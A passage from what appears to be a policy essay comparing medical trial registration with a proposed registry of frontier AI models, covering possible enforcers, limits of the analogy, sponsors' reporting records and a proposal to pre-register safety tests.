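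It is unclear how much the register contributed to the change, because stricter European rules on medical devices took effect between the two counts and hospitals were presumably also asking for evidence. The new studies were no more independent than the earlier ones. Researchers without ties to the company produced 49% of the studies in the first count and 45% of those added by the second. A registry that only records whether a product has a published study would not show whether that study was independent.

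### Do AI developers have an equivalent of the journals?

The journals' rule worked because researchers needed to publish in them, trials were easy to count, and everyone knew the deadline. A single deadline also helped researchers who, in Granovetter's terms, would otherwise have waited for others to go first.

Public releases of frontier models meet the second and third conditions fairly well. Anyone can list them, and California already requires a transparency report by the day of deployment. The first condition is harder to meet. Medical journals could enforce registration because scientists' careers depend on publication, the leading journals acted together, and a journal that rejected an unregistered trial had plenty of other papers to print.

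| Possible gatekeeper | What it could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business and government buyers | Contracts | They rarely act together, and many want the best model whatever its paperwork |
| Cloud hosts | Computing power, or a place in their catalogue of models | Several of the largest also develop models or invest in developers |
| Insurers | Cover for damage a model causes | A developer may be able to operate without it |
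| Regulators | Permission to sell | In most places developers don't need permission |

Regulators could be the most powerful of the four, but they have more influence when they can withhold approval than when they can only impose fines. Companies that needed the FDA's approval for a new drug posted all their results, while many sponsors that faced only a possible fine did not. Like those fines, the California and New York laws on frontier models rely mainly on penalties after a breach. The proposals for national AI registries would work more like FDA approval, because they would ban the use of unregistered models.

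Without a new law, the most realistic way to enforce a registry is through large buyers. If a group of banks, hospitals and government departments agreed to buy only models with a complete registry entry, a developer would lose business by leaving fields blank. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some support for this, since its three highest-scoring developers all sell mainly to businesses. Independent testers could also refuse to rank a model without a system card, much as journals refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but they would soon lose readers if their ranking left out the best model.

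### The case against the comparison

The biggest difference between medicine and AI is probably the balance of power. Medicine had thousands of researchers and only a few leading journals, so no single researcher could bargain. Frontier AI has a few developers and thousands of customers, so a hospital that refuses to use the leading model may lose more than the developer does.

The journals also asked for relatively little. Registering a trial meant disclosing its existence and basic design, and many companies still left out the main outcome to be measured. Trial results are closer to what a system card contains, and sponsors posted fewer than two thirds of those due by 2019, twelve years after the law passed. Trial registration, whose success some supporters of an AI registry cite, was therefore easier to achieve than the reporting of results. The evidence suggests that a registry could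 get developers to list their models fairly quickly, but that getting them to publish unfavourable test results would be much harder.

Trials are also easier to define than models. Each trial has a plan, a first patient and a date when the last measurement is due. A developer can update a model every few weeks, sell several versions of it and use others only internally. Even with trials, it took ten years to settle which ones the 2007 law covered.

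Registration also works in medicine because sponsors name the main outcome before the trial starts, so readers can check whether the published paper reports it. A developer usually writes a system card after testing, when it already knows which results look good. A registry of finished system cards would show which cards are missing, but it couldn't show that a developer had left out a test.

Doctors have professional duties to patients, and people had been calling for trial registration for decades before medical journals required it. AI developers have a much shorter history of shared expectations, and most of their peers are also their competitors.

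Frontier developers have lawyers and staff who can track deadlines, which is one reason to expect them to do better than the average trial sponsor. DeVito and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors. The odds were about twelve times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Many late reporters were small organisations with little experience of the rules. But a large company that misses a deadline is less likely to have forgotten it, and companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported.

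An AI registry could still copy the most useful part of trial registration. Developers would enter each planned safety test before running it, including the result that would count as a failure, and add the outcome when they release the model. They may often need to change tests as they learn what the model can do. They could update their entries, as trial sponsors can, and a dated record of each change would let readers judge whether the reason was a good one.
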